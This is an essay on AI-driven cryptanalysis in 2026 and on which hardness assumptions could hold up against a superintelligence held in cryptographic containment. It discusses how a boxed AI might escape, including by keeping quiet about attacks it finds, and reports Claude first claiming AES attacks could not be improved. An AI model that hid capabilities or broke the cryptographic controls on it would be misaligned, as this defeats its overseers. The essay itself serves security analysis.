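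| Sept 2026 | RSA-260 and RSA-896 | People working with AI agents found the factors | Faster computing |
| Nov 2026 | RSA | Rumours spread that AI had broken it | False alarm |
| Nov 2026 | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards | A new quantum attack costs far more than 2^1000 steps | No practical loss |
| Dec 2026 | Unnamed cryptography in current use | Two companies reported weaknesses | Details secret |

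### Forecasts that failed before AI

In 1977 the science writer Martin Gardner challenged readers of *Scientific American* to decrypt a message whose RSA public key contained the 129-digit number RSA-129. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best method and the fastest computers of the day. In 1994 about 600 volunteers factored RSA-129 in about eight months by sharing the work over the internet. That was about 6 × 10^16 times faster than Rivest's estimate, a difference of 56 bits. Using about 1,600 machines accounts for 11 of those bits. The rest came from faster computers and better algorithms, especially the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance had published in 1981. RSA's inventors had recommended 200-digit numbers for real use, and researchers factored one of that length in 2005.

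Rivest made another forecast in 1999, with a puzzle called LCS35 that he expected to last 35 years. The solver starts with 2 and squares it about 80 trillion times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a 2048-bit number n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. Rivest could find the answer almost at once because he knew the prime factors of n.

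A small example shows the shortcut. With n = 33, squaring 2 five times and keeping only the remainder after each division by 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. This is the remainder of 2^32. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 steps, and so can reduce the exponent from 32 to 12. Dividing 2^12 = 4,096 by 33 also leaves 4. With 80 trillion squarings, the shortcut replaces an exponent about 80 trillion bits long with one of at most 2048 bits.

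The programmer Bernard Fabrot finished all the squarings in April 2019, after running one core of a desktop processor for about three and a half years. Another team, using a specialised chip, was about to finish after two months. Nobody had factored n or found a way to skip squarings. Rivest's hardness assumption held, but he had underestimated how fast computers and software would do the work.

In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru completely broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key that its designers expected to withstand quantum computers. SIKE had reached the fourth round of a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The attack recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on one processor core, although the designers had aimed to make that version as hard to break as AES-128, a cipher with a 128-bit key. It relied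 on a theorem from 1997, so experts could have found the weakness at any time during the five years they spent reviewing SIKE. Longer keys would not have fixed the weakness, because the attack's running time grows only polynomially with key length.

People remember these cases because the forecasts failed, so they are a poor guide to how often forecasts fail. RSA has survived since 1977 with longer keys, and nobody has publicly broken the full AES cipher since NIST adopted it in 2001.

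### Claude's attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the first time an AI seriously damaged a candidate standard. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that its designers submitted after NIST asked in 2022 for more schemes that could withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years and let it through to the third round. Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

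HAWK relies on the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. Researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack easier, but nobody knew whether anyone could find one until Claude did.

For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge, the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic ran the full attack, so anyone can check that it works. The number of steps still grows exponentially with key size, and the larger versions remain impractical to attack. The designers would have to double the key size to restore the original level of security. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought this would probably end HAWK's chances of becoming a standard, because its main attraction was efficiency.

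The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The researcher's advice was mostly about how to organise the project. Several copies of Claude worked in parallel. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

In two years of review, experts had therefore missed something that an AI found in less than three days. But cryptographers had only recently started to build on the lattice isomorphism problem, so HAWK had received far less attention than RSA or AES. Claude's attack also does not affect the other lattice schemes in NIST's competition.

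### Weakened versions of established ciphers

AES-128 encrypts data by scrambling it in ten successive rounds. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how close attacks are getting to the full cipher. Claude improved the best attack of its type on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. An attacker would still need the keyholder to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which would take 1.3 million years even at 10^18 messages a second.

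Claude first reported that AES was too well studied for anyone to improve on the published attacks. After a researcher sent it a few short messages telling it to look for new ideas instead of easy targets, it found a new idea within days. Developers who test whether a model can break a cipher could wrongly conclude that it can't if they accept its first answer.

Claude found the attack in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking it, because the attack is too large for anyone to run.

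Claude did more damage to weakened versions of two less prominent ciphers, LEA and Serpent. LEA is a cipher for low-power devices, with 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Claude also found a practical attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds, where the published attack needed more than 2^70 pairs of messages and 2^90 decryptions. Anthropic reports gains of less than tenfold against the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. None of these attacks affects a full cipher in use, but the LEA result shows that a single advance can turn an infeasible attack into one that takes less than an hour.

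### How widespread is the ability?

Anthropic and several universities also built CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 codebreaking tasks taken mainly from four NIST competitions. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) gives results for three versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download.

| Type of scheme | What the models broke |
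|---|---|
| Schemes with a known practical attack | 65% to 86% of them, depending on the model |
| Schemes with no known practical attack, at full strength | 6 to 12 |
| Scaled-down versions of those schemes | 24 to 61 |

The results for schemes with known attacks may partly reflect the models' training data. The results for the other schemes are more informative, because nobody had published a practical attack on them. The models also found a previously unknown flaw in the cipher SpoC and an error in the published security proof for the encryption scheme KINDI. One of the five models was openly available, so restricting access to the most capable models would not prevent others from using this ability.

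Green, writing just after the HAWK result, thought that AI was already good at reading the whole literature on a problem and combining known techniques more thoroughly than people had. The HAWK attack used only familiar techniques. He saw less sign of the original insight needed to break a full cipher like AES. Designers make such ciphers messy on purpose, while public-key systems need a neat mathematical structure that lets the keyholder reverse the calculation. Green thought AI had more room for progress on public-key systems, because few people have studied even the older problems closely.

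He also warned that models produce many results that look convincing but are wrong. People can test a complete attack by running it, but they may need weeks to check a small theoretical improvement. In his own research he found models helpful up to a certain point and then suddenly useless, although that point keeps moving.

### A new proof that lattice problems are hard

One of the results that followed in August was more original, and it helped the defenders. The closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given point off the lattice. An easier version accepts any lattice point whose distance is within some factor of the smallest possible, and it gets easier as the factor grows.

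Cryptographers want to know how large the factor can be while the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Since the late 1990s, theorists had proved hardness only for factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of the dimension n. On 1 August OpenAI published a proof for n^(1/400). People using other models quickly improved this to n^(1/28) and n^(1/8). Within days, an anonymous user of the social network X had a proof for every power below n^(1/2).

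Theorists have good reason to think that the problem stops being NP-hard at a factor of n^(1/2), so the result is close to the best possible. In 1,000 dimensions, n^(1/400) is about 1.02 and n^(1/2) is about 32. Lattice cryptography uses related problems with larger factors, such as n or n^1.5, which are 1,000 and about 32,000 in the same dimension. The known fast algorithms achieve only factors close to 2^n.

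The lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert called the proof elegant and really original in Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026). The problems that cryptography uses were far outside the range where theorists had proved hardness, and are now just outside it. Peikert found this reassuring but described it as "kind of a vibes thing", since the proof doesn't cover the factors that cryptography uses. The proof also concerns the worst case and assumes that P ≠ NP.

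Three papers posted within a few days of one another gave faster algorithms for the shortest vector problem, which is to find the nonzero lattice point closest to the origin. At least some of the teams used AI. Since 2015, the fastest algorithm proven to work had taken about 2^n steps for a lattice of dimension n, and the new ones take a little over 2^(0.7n). Peikert said that this does not change security estimates for lattice encryption, because cryptographers already base them on faster methods that work in practice but have no proof.

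### The dihedral coset problem

Shor's quantum algorithm breaks RSA by finding a repeating pattern, like a regular polygon that looks the same after each turn. The dihedral coset problem involves reflections as well as turns, and no known quantum method seems to solve it quickly. A fast solution would also solve the lattice problems behind most post-quantum encryption.

In early August, Daniel Simon posted a paper claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Reviewers soon found gaps in the proofs of two lemmas. Peikert said on 13 August that the errors were substantial and did not seem easy to fix, but that a flawed proof did not rule out the approach. When Security Cryptography Whatever released the interview later that month, its hosts had added a link to a further paper and the comment that the attack "looks like it's busted".

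Similarly, in April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, and other researchers found an error in about a week. Such claims are hard to settle because nobody has a quantum computer large enough to run the algorithm, even on small examples. HAWK's designers, by contrast, could check Claude's attack by running it.

### Classic McEliece and the meaning of a distinguisher

Robert McEliece's 1978 encryption system relies on error-correcting codes. A simple code sends 1 as 111, so a receiver who gets 101 can still tell that the sender meant 1. In McEliece's system, the public key describes a much more powerful code in scrambled form. The sender encodes a message with it and deliberately adds errors, which the keyholder can remove by using the code's hidden structure. To anyone else the code looks random, and nobody knows a fast way to correct errors in a random code.

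*Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster distinguisher, a method for telling a McEliece public key from random data. It takes n^(O(log n)) steps on an ordinary computer, where n is the length of the code. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For n = 1,024, ignoring constants, n^(log n) is 2^100, while 2^n is 2^1024.

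*A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026) compares the estimated computation needed for the new distinguisher with that needed for older attacks on Classic McEliece, the modern version of the McEliece cryptosystem.

| Method | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New distinguisher | 2^114 | 2^124 |
| Decrypting a message by treating the code as random | 2^151 | 2^287 |
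| Best earlier attack on the hidden structure | 2^298 | 2^691 |

The new method would also need 13 to 380 exabytes of working memory, and the estimate of the computation required excludes the time spent moving that data. The method is therefore far from practical.

Cryptographers disagree about how much the new distinguisher matters. The team behind Classic McEliece has never claimed that its public keys look random. After an earlier distinguisher appeared in 2024, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein wrote for the team that "even a fast distinguisher wouldn't violate the Classic McEliece security claims". He added that the earlier distinguisher required more computation than the usual decryption attack. Ivezic observes that only the first point still holds, because the new distinguisher requires less computation than that attack.

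Peikert thinks the result matters because a method that can recognise hidden structure can often be turned into one that reads messages. Ghoshal and colleagues describe such a method, which adds the encrypted message to the public key and uses the distinguisher to find where the sender put the errors. They could not prove that this always works, and they describe the resources it needs as "far beyond practical reach". In partial experiments, the method detected every error position in 1,769 of 1,800 trials.

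Peikert also had an older reason to doubt McEliece's system. Over the years, designers had proposed many variants with smaller keys, and other researchers had broken nearly all of them. Nobody had given him a convincing explanation of why the original should be different.

No security claim has failed, and the new method can't decrypt messages. But Classic McEliece was considered the cautious choice partly because no known method could detect its hidden structure with less computation than it takes to decrypt a message, and the new method can.

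The main idea came from Ghoshal and colleagues, not AI. While trying to build a system for searching a database privately, they realised that the flaw in their design also applied to McEliece. They used AI to check the results, improve the cost estimates and draft some of the proofs. One of the oldest public-key systems lost much of its security margin after nearly 50 years because people approached it from a neighbouring field. A strong optimiser could make such connections far more often.

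### The factoring records

For six years, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 with the help of Devin, the company's coding agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude.

Both used the number field sieve. For a number N, the standard estimate of how its work grows is

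e^(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, a difference of less than three bits of security. The records are therefore consistent with what cryptographers had expected of this algorithm. The AI agents mainly adapted it to run on graphics processors.

By the same formula, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. Weis factored RSA-896 in about 30 GPU-years, so a 1024-bit number would take around 900. An organisation with 10,000 graphics processors could do that in about a month, if the final stage, which is hard to split among processors, did not slow it down. The improvements that Google DeepMind's agents made in November reduce the work further. Security agencies have advised against 1024-bit keys for more than a decade.

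### Anthropic's lattice papers

In late November, rumours spread for two weeks that AI had secretly broken a major form of encryption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the claims about RSA were false. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on results from an internal research version of Claude. One describes a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for agreeing on keys and signing documents. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

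A new panel of experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, studied the papers before publication. It estimated that the quantum attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. NIST intended those versions to be about as hard to break as AES-128, which an attacker can break by trying all 2^128 possible keys. The attack is therefore much slower than methods that are already impractical, and it does not weaken the standards at the key sizes in use.

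The panel expects researchers to make the attack more efficient, but nobody knows whether they can make it practical. The result still matters because about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, and some of that data will have to stay secret for decades. Anthropic thinks its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

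Practical homomorphic encryption also relies on structured lattices, so the same doubt applies to Christiano's cryptographic box. The panel found no new attack that runs on an ordinary computer against the widely used lattice systems, and no improved quantum attack against less structured lattices.

### The December disclosures

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement that the NSA released the same day, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the NSA named neither the companies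 nor the algorithms.

Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call to move faster, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that answered some of the questions. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so better software cannot remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended.

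The British government has also seen evidence of the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid but no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

### Which cryptography is affected?

The most detailed public guess came from the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda on the day of the NSA's warning. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

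Elliptic-curve systems secure most web connections and sign cryptocurrency payments. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y^2 = x^3 + ax + b, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. A private key is a secret whole number k, and the public key is the point you get by adding a fixed starting point to itself k times. The hard problem is finding k from the public key. On a 256-bit curve, the best published method for ordinary computers takes about 2^128 steps. Shor's algorithm would find k quickly on a large quantum computer.

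Valsorda based the inference on what the NSA included and left out:

- The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, which singles out the common 256-bit ones.
- It also listed a type of encryption that usually relies on curves of about the same size.
- It did not list RSA, and it accepted 3072-bit RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes.
- It allowed systems that combine a 256-bit curve with ML-KEM, although it had previously opposed such combinations. Valsorda took this as a sign of haste.

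He also thought the discovery must concern ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a serious threat without large quantum computers to run it.

In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), the security engineer Ryan Hurst draws a more cautious conclusion from the same document. He points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so the NSA would have listed the same algorithms whether or not anyone had found a new attack. Hurst suspects that the NSA simply expects more surprises from AI and knows how slowly governments replace their equipment, but he thinks the public wording cannot show which reading is right.

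Hurst has the better argument about the list itself. Matishak and Martin likewise note that the NSA did not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that it does not currently approve any of them for national security systems. Valsorda's point about the combined systems is harder to explain with earlier guidance, though it would also fit a general wish to move faster.

Later reporting supports Valsorda on the type of cryptography affected. On 8 December, TMTPost's *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞* relayed a *New York Times* report that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. Unnamed sources in the report said Anthropic found it in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. Neither company confirmed this, and TMTPost gives no figure for how much security the curves have lost.

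### What remains secret

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the discovery has greatly reduced a security margin and might lead to a full break. The companies have not published their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries or the cost of an attack. They have restricted access to the findings and added safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

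The US government asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had paused. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes a shutdown the NSA has already imposed and rules it has proposed for future research.

Soghoian argues that stopping the research is unwise and will not work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom OpenAI and Anthropic cite, also thinks that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. A pause would reduce the risk of theft, but people would also know less about which assumptions a strong optimiser could defeat.

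Secrecy also makes it harder to judge any containment scheme that relies on a hard problem. Outsiders usually have to estimate a system's bits of security from the best published attack. Intelligence agencies may always have known better attacks than the public. At least two companies now know better attacks too, so anyone who relies on the published figures for the affected systems will overestimate their security.

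## Which hardness assumptions are acceptable against a superintelligence?

Cryptographers can rarely prove that a problem is hard. They decide which unproved assumptions to trust by asking whether anyone could show that the assumption was false if it were, whether it is simple, whether typical instances are as hard as the worst ones, and whether experts have attacked it for years. These tests work best when the reviewers are at least as good at finding attacks as the attackers, and they would not be if the attacker were a superintelligence.

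### Assumptions that somebody can refute

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Moni Naor proposed that a false assumption should be easy to expose. A tester must be able to generate random challenges and check the answers quickly, and anyone who could break the assumption must be able to solve the challenges. The assumption that factoring is hard meets this standard, because a tester can multiply two random primes, publish the product, and check an answer with one multiplication.

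Some assumptions are not falsifiable. Certain compact proof systems assume that a program can produce a particular kind of number pair only if it has the secret exponent that links the two numbers. Refuting this would require showing that a program produced the pair without having the exponent, and no simple test can show that. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved in 2011 that the standard type of security proof cannot base short, non-interactive arguments on any falsifiable assumption. The compact zero-knowledge proofs in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan therefore need a less testable assumption, such as an idealised hash function.

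Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai argued in *Cryptographic Assumptions* (2016) that falsifiability is too weak a test. The assumption "this cipher is secure" is usually falsifiable, so a designer could "prove" a cipher secure by assuming that it is. They wanted assumptions that describe a computational problem without mentioning the system built on it. Factoring and learning with errors, the lattice problem behind homomorphic encryption, both qualify. Many systems can rely on the same problem, so anyone who attacks one of them also tests the assumption behind the others.

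Both tests are still useful against a superintelligence, because mistakes are easier to find in a simple statement. But an unsolved challenge is evidence of hardness only if anyone who could solve it would say so. If the reports about elliptic curves are right, Anthropic knew of a weakness in October and the public heard nothing until December. An AI trying to escape containment would have even less reason to disclose a solution and claim a prize.

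### Typical instances and worst cases

A cryptosystem is useless if most of its keys are weak. Mathematicians have proved that, for cryptosystems based on some problems, most keys can be weak only if all of them are.

For example, suppose the secret is an exponent k, the public value is 2^k modulo 11, and that value is 7. An attacker has a method that fails on 7 but works on 3. The attacker doubles 7 to get 14, which is 3 modulo 11, and the method returns 8 as the exponent for 3. Doubling added one to the exponent, so k = 7. On elliptic curves, an attacker can similarly shift the secret exponent by a random amount, so an attack that recovered one key in a thousand would recover any key after about a thousand tries.

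Miklós Ajtai proved a stronger result for lattices in 1996. His reduction takes any lattice and adds enough random noise to hide its particular shape, which produces random instances of another problem. Solutions to those instances reveal short vectors in the original lattice. Oded Regev proved a similar result for learning with errors in 2005, although his reduction needs a quantum computer. A fast method for breaking typical keys would therefore solve certain lattice problems in every case.

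Worst-case to average-case reductions are theorems, so they hold against any attacker. They rule out the possibility that designers have accidentally chosen easy cases of a hard problem, but they do not show that the problem is hard. Elliptic curves have such a reduction, and AI has still reportedly found a weakness in them. The reductions for lattice problems are also so inefficient that they guarantee almost nothing at the key sizes in use.

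### Years of public attack

The oldest test is to publish a problem and wait. How much the waiting proves depends on who was looking, which a calculation with made-up figures can show. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a fast attack exists. If it exists, reviewers would have found it by now with a probability of 90%. They have found nothing, so the chance that one exists falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

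Now suppose the attack, if it exists, is of a kind that human reviewers would have found only 10% of the time. Their failure to find it lowers the chance that it exists from 20% to only about 18%, so it is little evidence against attacks that only a better searcher would be likely to find.

The type of problem also matters. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike's argument that AI may have fewer ways to make progress on factoring than on other problems. Language models do well in mathematics partly by connecting specialities that no single person knows. Factoring is so famous and easy to state that a specialist in almost any field would notice if a new idea applied to it. This is plausible, but it only concerns overlooked connections between existing ideas and would not protect factoring from an original idea.

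AI can also improve the test by helping human reviewers search for attacks. Valsorda takes some comfort from Anthropic's lattice papers, because they show that AI companies are examining the new standards and have found nothing better than a purely theoretical attack. This is better evidence than the lack of published attacks by humans, but it covers only the models used in the search and the results their owners chose to publish.

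### Human ignorance

Some systems are secure only because nobody has found an attack that certainly exists. Phillip Rogaway described this problem in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006), using hash functions as an example.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of almost any length into 256 bits. Software uses these bits as a fingerprint, so two files with the same fingerprint, called a collision, could let an attacker swap a harmful file for an approved one. Collisions must exist because there are 2^257 strings of 257 bits and only 2^256 fingerprints. A very short program could break SHA-256 instantly by printing a colliding pair that its author had written into it, so the claim that no efficient program can find a collision is false. Users are protected because nobody knows which program to write.

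In 2017, researchers in Amsterdam and at Google found two inputs with the same hash (a collision) for the older hash function SHA-1, after about 2^63 evaluations of the function. The pair had existed since SHA-1 was published in 1995, and anyone can now copy it.

Rogaway's remedy was to require a security proof to give an explicit recipe for turning an attack on the system into a collision, so that anyone who broke the system would also know a collision. The assumption then becomes a claim about what people know. Such a claim is reasonable in commerce, where the relevant knowledge is other people's, but operators cannot observe what a superintelligence knows.

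Operators can partly fix the problem for hashing by picking a random 128-bit key after the AI's training has finished and mixing it into every hash. The AI cannot have stored a collision for each of the 2^128 possible keys, so it would have to find one for the chosen key. This fix still assumes that no efficient method finds collisions for a random key, but that assumption might be true.

In a looser sense, human ignorance has protected other systems too. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that the weaknesses they found in current cryptography "have always existed". Part of the affected systems' security came from nobody having noticed that the problem they relied on was easier than it looked.

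### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody knows how much computational hardness an overseer can rely on. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Russell Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds that differ in which kinds of hardness exist. It illustrates them with a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by setting a problem that he cannot solve but whose answer the teacher can show the class. An overseer trying to lock out a cleverer AI is in much the same position.

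| World | What is true there | How the teacher fares | Cryptography available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equally useful in practice | Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check | None that needs a hardness assumption |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but typical instances are easy | Finding a hard instance takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss | None that needs a hardness assumption |
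| Pessiland | Typical instances can be hard, but one-way functions do not exist | The teacher can stump Gauss but doesn't know the answers either | Almost none |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | The teacher can set problems with answers that only the teacher knows | Symmetric ciphers and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | The teacher and a favourite pupil can agree on such a problem aloud, in front of Gauss | Almost everything, including public-key encryption |

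A symmetric cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so both sides need the key beforehand. In Minicrypt, they would have to meet to share it or rely on someone they both trust.

Impagliazzo's worlds differ in which algorithms exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Even in Cryptomania, where secure public-key cryptography is possible, every public-key system now in use might have an undiscovered fast attack, and a secure one might not have been invented yet. Human cryptographers have so far behaved as though they lived in Cryptomania. A strong optimiser would find more of the attacks and secure systems that exist, so cryptography in practice would more closely match what is possible in our world.

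### The argument that public-key encryption may be impossible

*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI might show that the real world is Minicrypt. There are countless ways to scramble data, and it would be surprising if tricks existed for reversing all of them. Public-key encryption needs much rarer mathematical structure, and the commentary suggests that any structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret in public may also be clean enough for an eavesdropper to exploit. It cites the quantum attack on factoring, the collapse of SIKE and the August result on McEliece.

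AI is well suited to finding such attacks because it is clear whether an attack on a cipher has recovered the key. Companies can use that signal to train models, starting with weakened ciphers and moving to stronger ones. Few people do this work now. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, which suggests, according to the commentary, that there are a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography.

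The argument gives good reason to expect that AI will break more public-key systems, but much less reason to think that all of them must fail. A thousand broken designs would not prove that the next one is breakable, and no known attack works against every design. AI Frontiers acknowledges that breaking one algorithm is much easier than proving that every relevant algorithm is breakable. It also describes the McEliece result as reducing the computation needed to find the key, whereas the new method mainly recognises keys.

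Losing public-key encryption would hurt a containment scheme less than it would hurt the internet. The operators of a token-fed chip can install a shared key at the factory, while two strangers on the web have no chance to share one beforehand. Schneier notes that Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, and mobile phone networks already managed keys with symmetric cryptography alone. For websites, AI Frontiers proposes trusted intermediaries who hand out keys, with any three of five needed to construct one. However, none of these substitutes would work for Christiano's cryptographic box.

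### The counter-case for lattices

Lattices offer the best reason to think public-key encryption is possible. Regev's theorem applies to typical keys, and the August proof brought NP-hardness close to the range that encryption uses. If learning with errors is hard, public-key encryption exists, and so does homomorphic encryption for programs of a fixed length.

Attempts to break lattice cryptography with AI have also largely failed. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose website lists 21 cryptographers as members, calls Anthropic's failure to find a better attack on unstructured lattices "meaningful evidence" for their security. Anthropic's new quantum attack works only on structured lattices.

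The details suggest that the attack matters more for the cryptographic box than for ordinary web traffic. A structured lattice has two size parameters, the degree n of each polynomial and the rank k, which is roughly the number of polynomials side by side. For a fixed k the attack takes n^(O(log n)) steps, but the number of steps rises very steeply with k. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by raising k. Aaronson, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, notes that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can make the attack scale better with k.

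Homomorphic encryption usually uses very few polynomials of very high degree n, often 2^15 or 2^16. Doubling n doubles the bits of security against an attack that takes 2^n steps. Against an attack that takes n^(c log n) steps, doubling n from 2^15 to 2^16 adds only 14%, because the bits of security grow with (log n)^2, and (16/15)^2 is about 1.14. If somebody made the quantum attack practical, larger parameters would add little security to a box built this way.

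CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices. The attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time and build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Szeider's analysis suggests that they pose no practical danger, since OpenAI's algorithm saves no work on any input that fits in a computer. But they are a second reason to avoid the extra symmetry.

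Unstructured lattices are less efficient than structured ones. A public key in FrodoKEM, an unstructured system, takes up at least 9,616 bytes, against 800 for the smallest version of ML-KEM, which is structured. The overhead is manageable for occasional messages, but it could be prohibitive for a boxed AI, which already runs 10,000 times slower than normal.

### Ranking the families

The order below assumes an AI that may find new algorithms and may get time on a quantum computer.

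| Rank | Family | Main reason for trust | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information-theoretic methods | Proofs cover every attacker | They do few tasks and need secret randomness |
| 2 | Symmetric ciphers and hashes | Little structure to exploit, and extra margin is cheap | No proof ties the usual designs to a well-studied problem |
| 3 | Unstructured lattices | Typical keys are as hard as the worst case, and AI has published no better attack | The underlying problem may be easier than it looks |
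| 4 | Structured lattices | The best attacks on the standards are still far out of reach | Their symmetry has already helped an attacker in theory |
| 5 | Codes | Random codes have resisted decoding since the 1960s | The hidden structure in McEliece keys has become easier to detect |
| 6 | Factoring and elliptic curves | Long and intense study | A large quantum computer breaks both, and 256-bit curves may already be weaker than expected |
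| 7 | Program obfuscation | A design with a security proof exists | Several assumptions must all hold |
| 8 | Quantum sampling | Nobody has simulated the largest random circuits | Small margins, weak checks and little study |

Cryptographers agree most about the top of the table. The second row differs from the public-key families because symmetric ciphers are deliberately messy. Schneier quotes a former Bletchley Park codebreaker's remark that "cryptography is a mixture of mathematics and muddle". In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) describes Matthew Green as pessimistic about symmetric ciphers too, but says he has more faith in how heavily cryptographers over-engineer them.

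Signatures built only from hashes belong with the hashes in the second row. Before signing one bit, an operator picks two random numbers and publishes their hashes. Revealing the first number signs a 0, and revealing the second signs a 1. A forger would have to reverse a hash. Longer messages need many such pairs, and NIST has standardised a practical version. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long, which hardly matters for a device that receives a few commands an hour.

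The ranking of the public-key families is more doubtful. In November Schneier placed lattices below RSA, with elliptic curves between them, because lattices have had less study. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) admits he was therefore surprised when the NSA urged everyone to move to lattices. He concluded that elliptic curves had probably lost much of their security margin, and later added that a reliable source had told him the 256-bit curve P-256 was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense, meaning weaker than expected. That claim is second-hand, but if it is true, the weakness was in elliptic curves, which have been studied more than lattices.

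Factoring and elliptic-curve assumptions are unacceptable unless operators can be sure that the AI will never gain access to a quantum computer, because a large enough one could break both. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* gives updated estimates of the machine needed to break 256-bit curves with Shor's algorithm, and Google has set a 2029 timeline for its own move to post-quantum cryptography. If the AI is confined to ordinary computers, 3072-bit RSA might be as acceptable as structured lattices.

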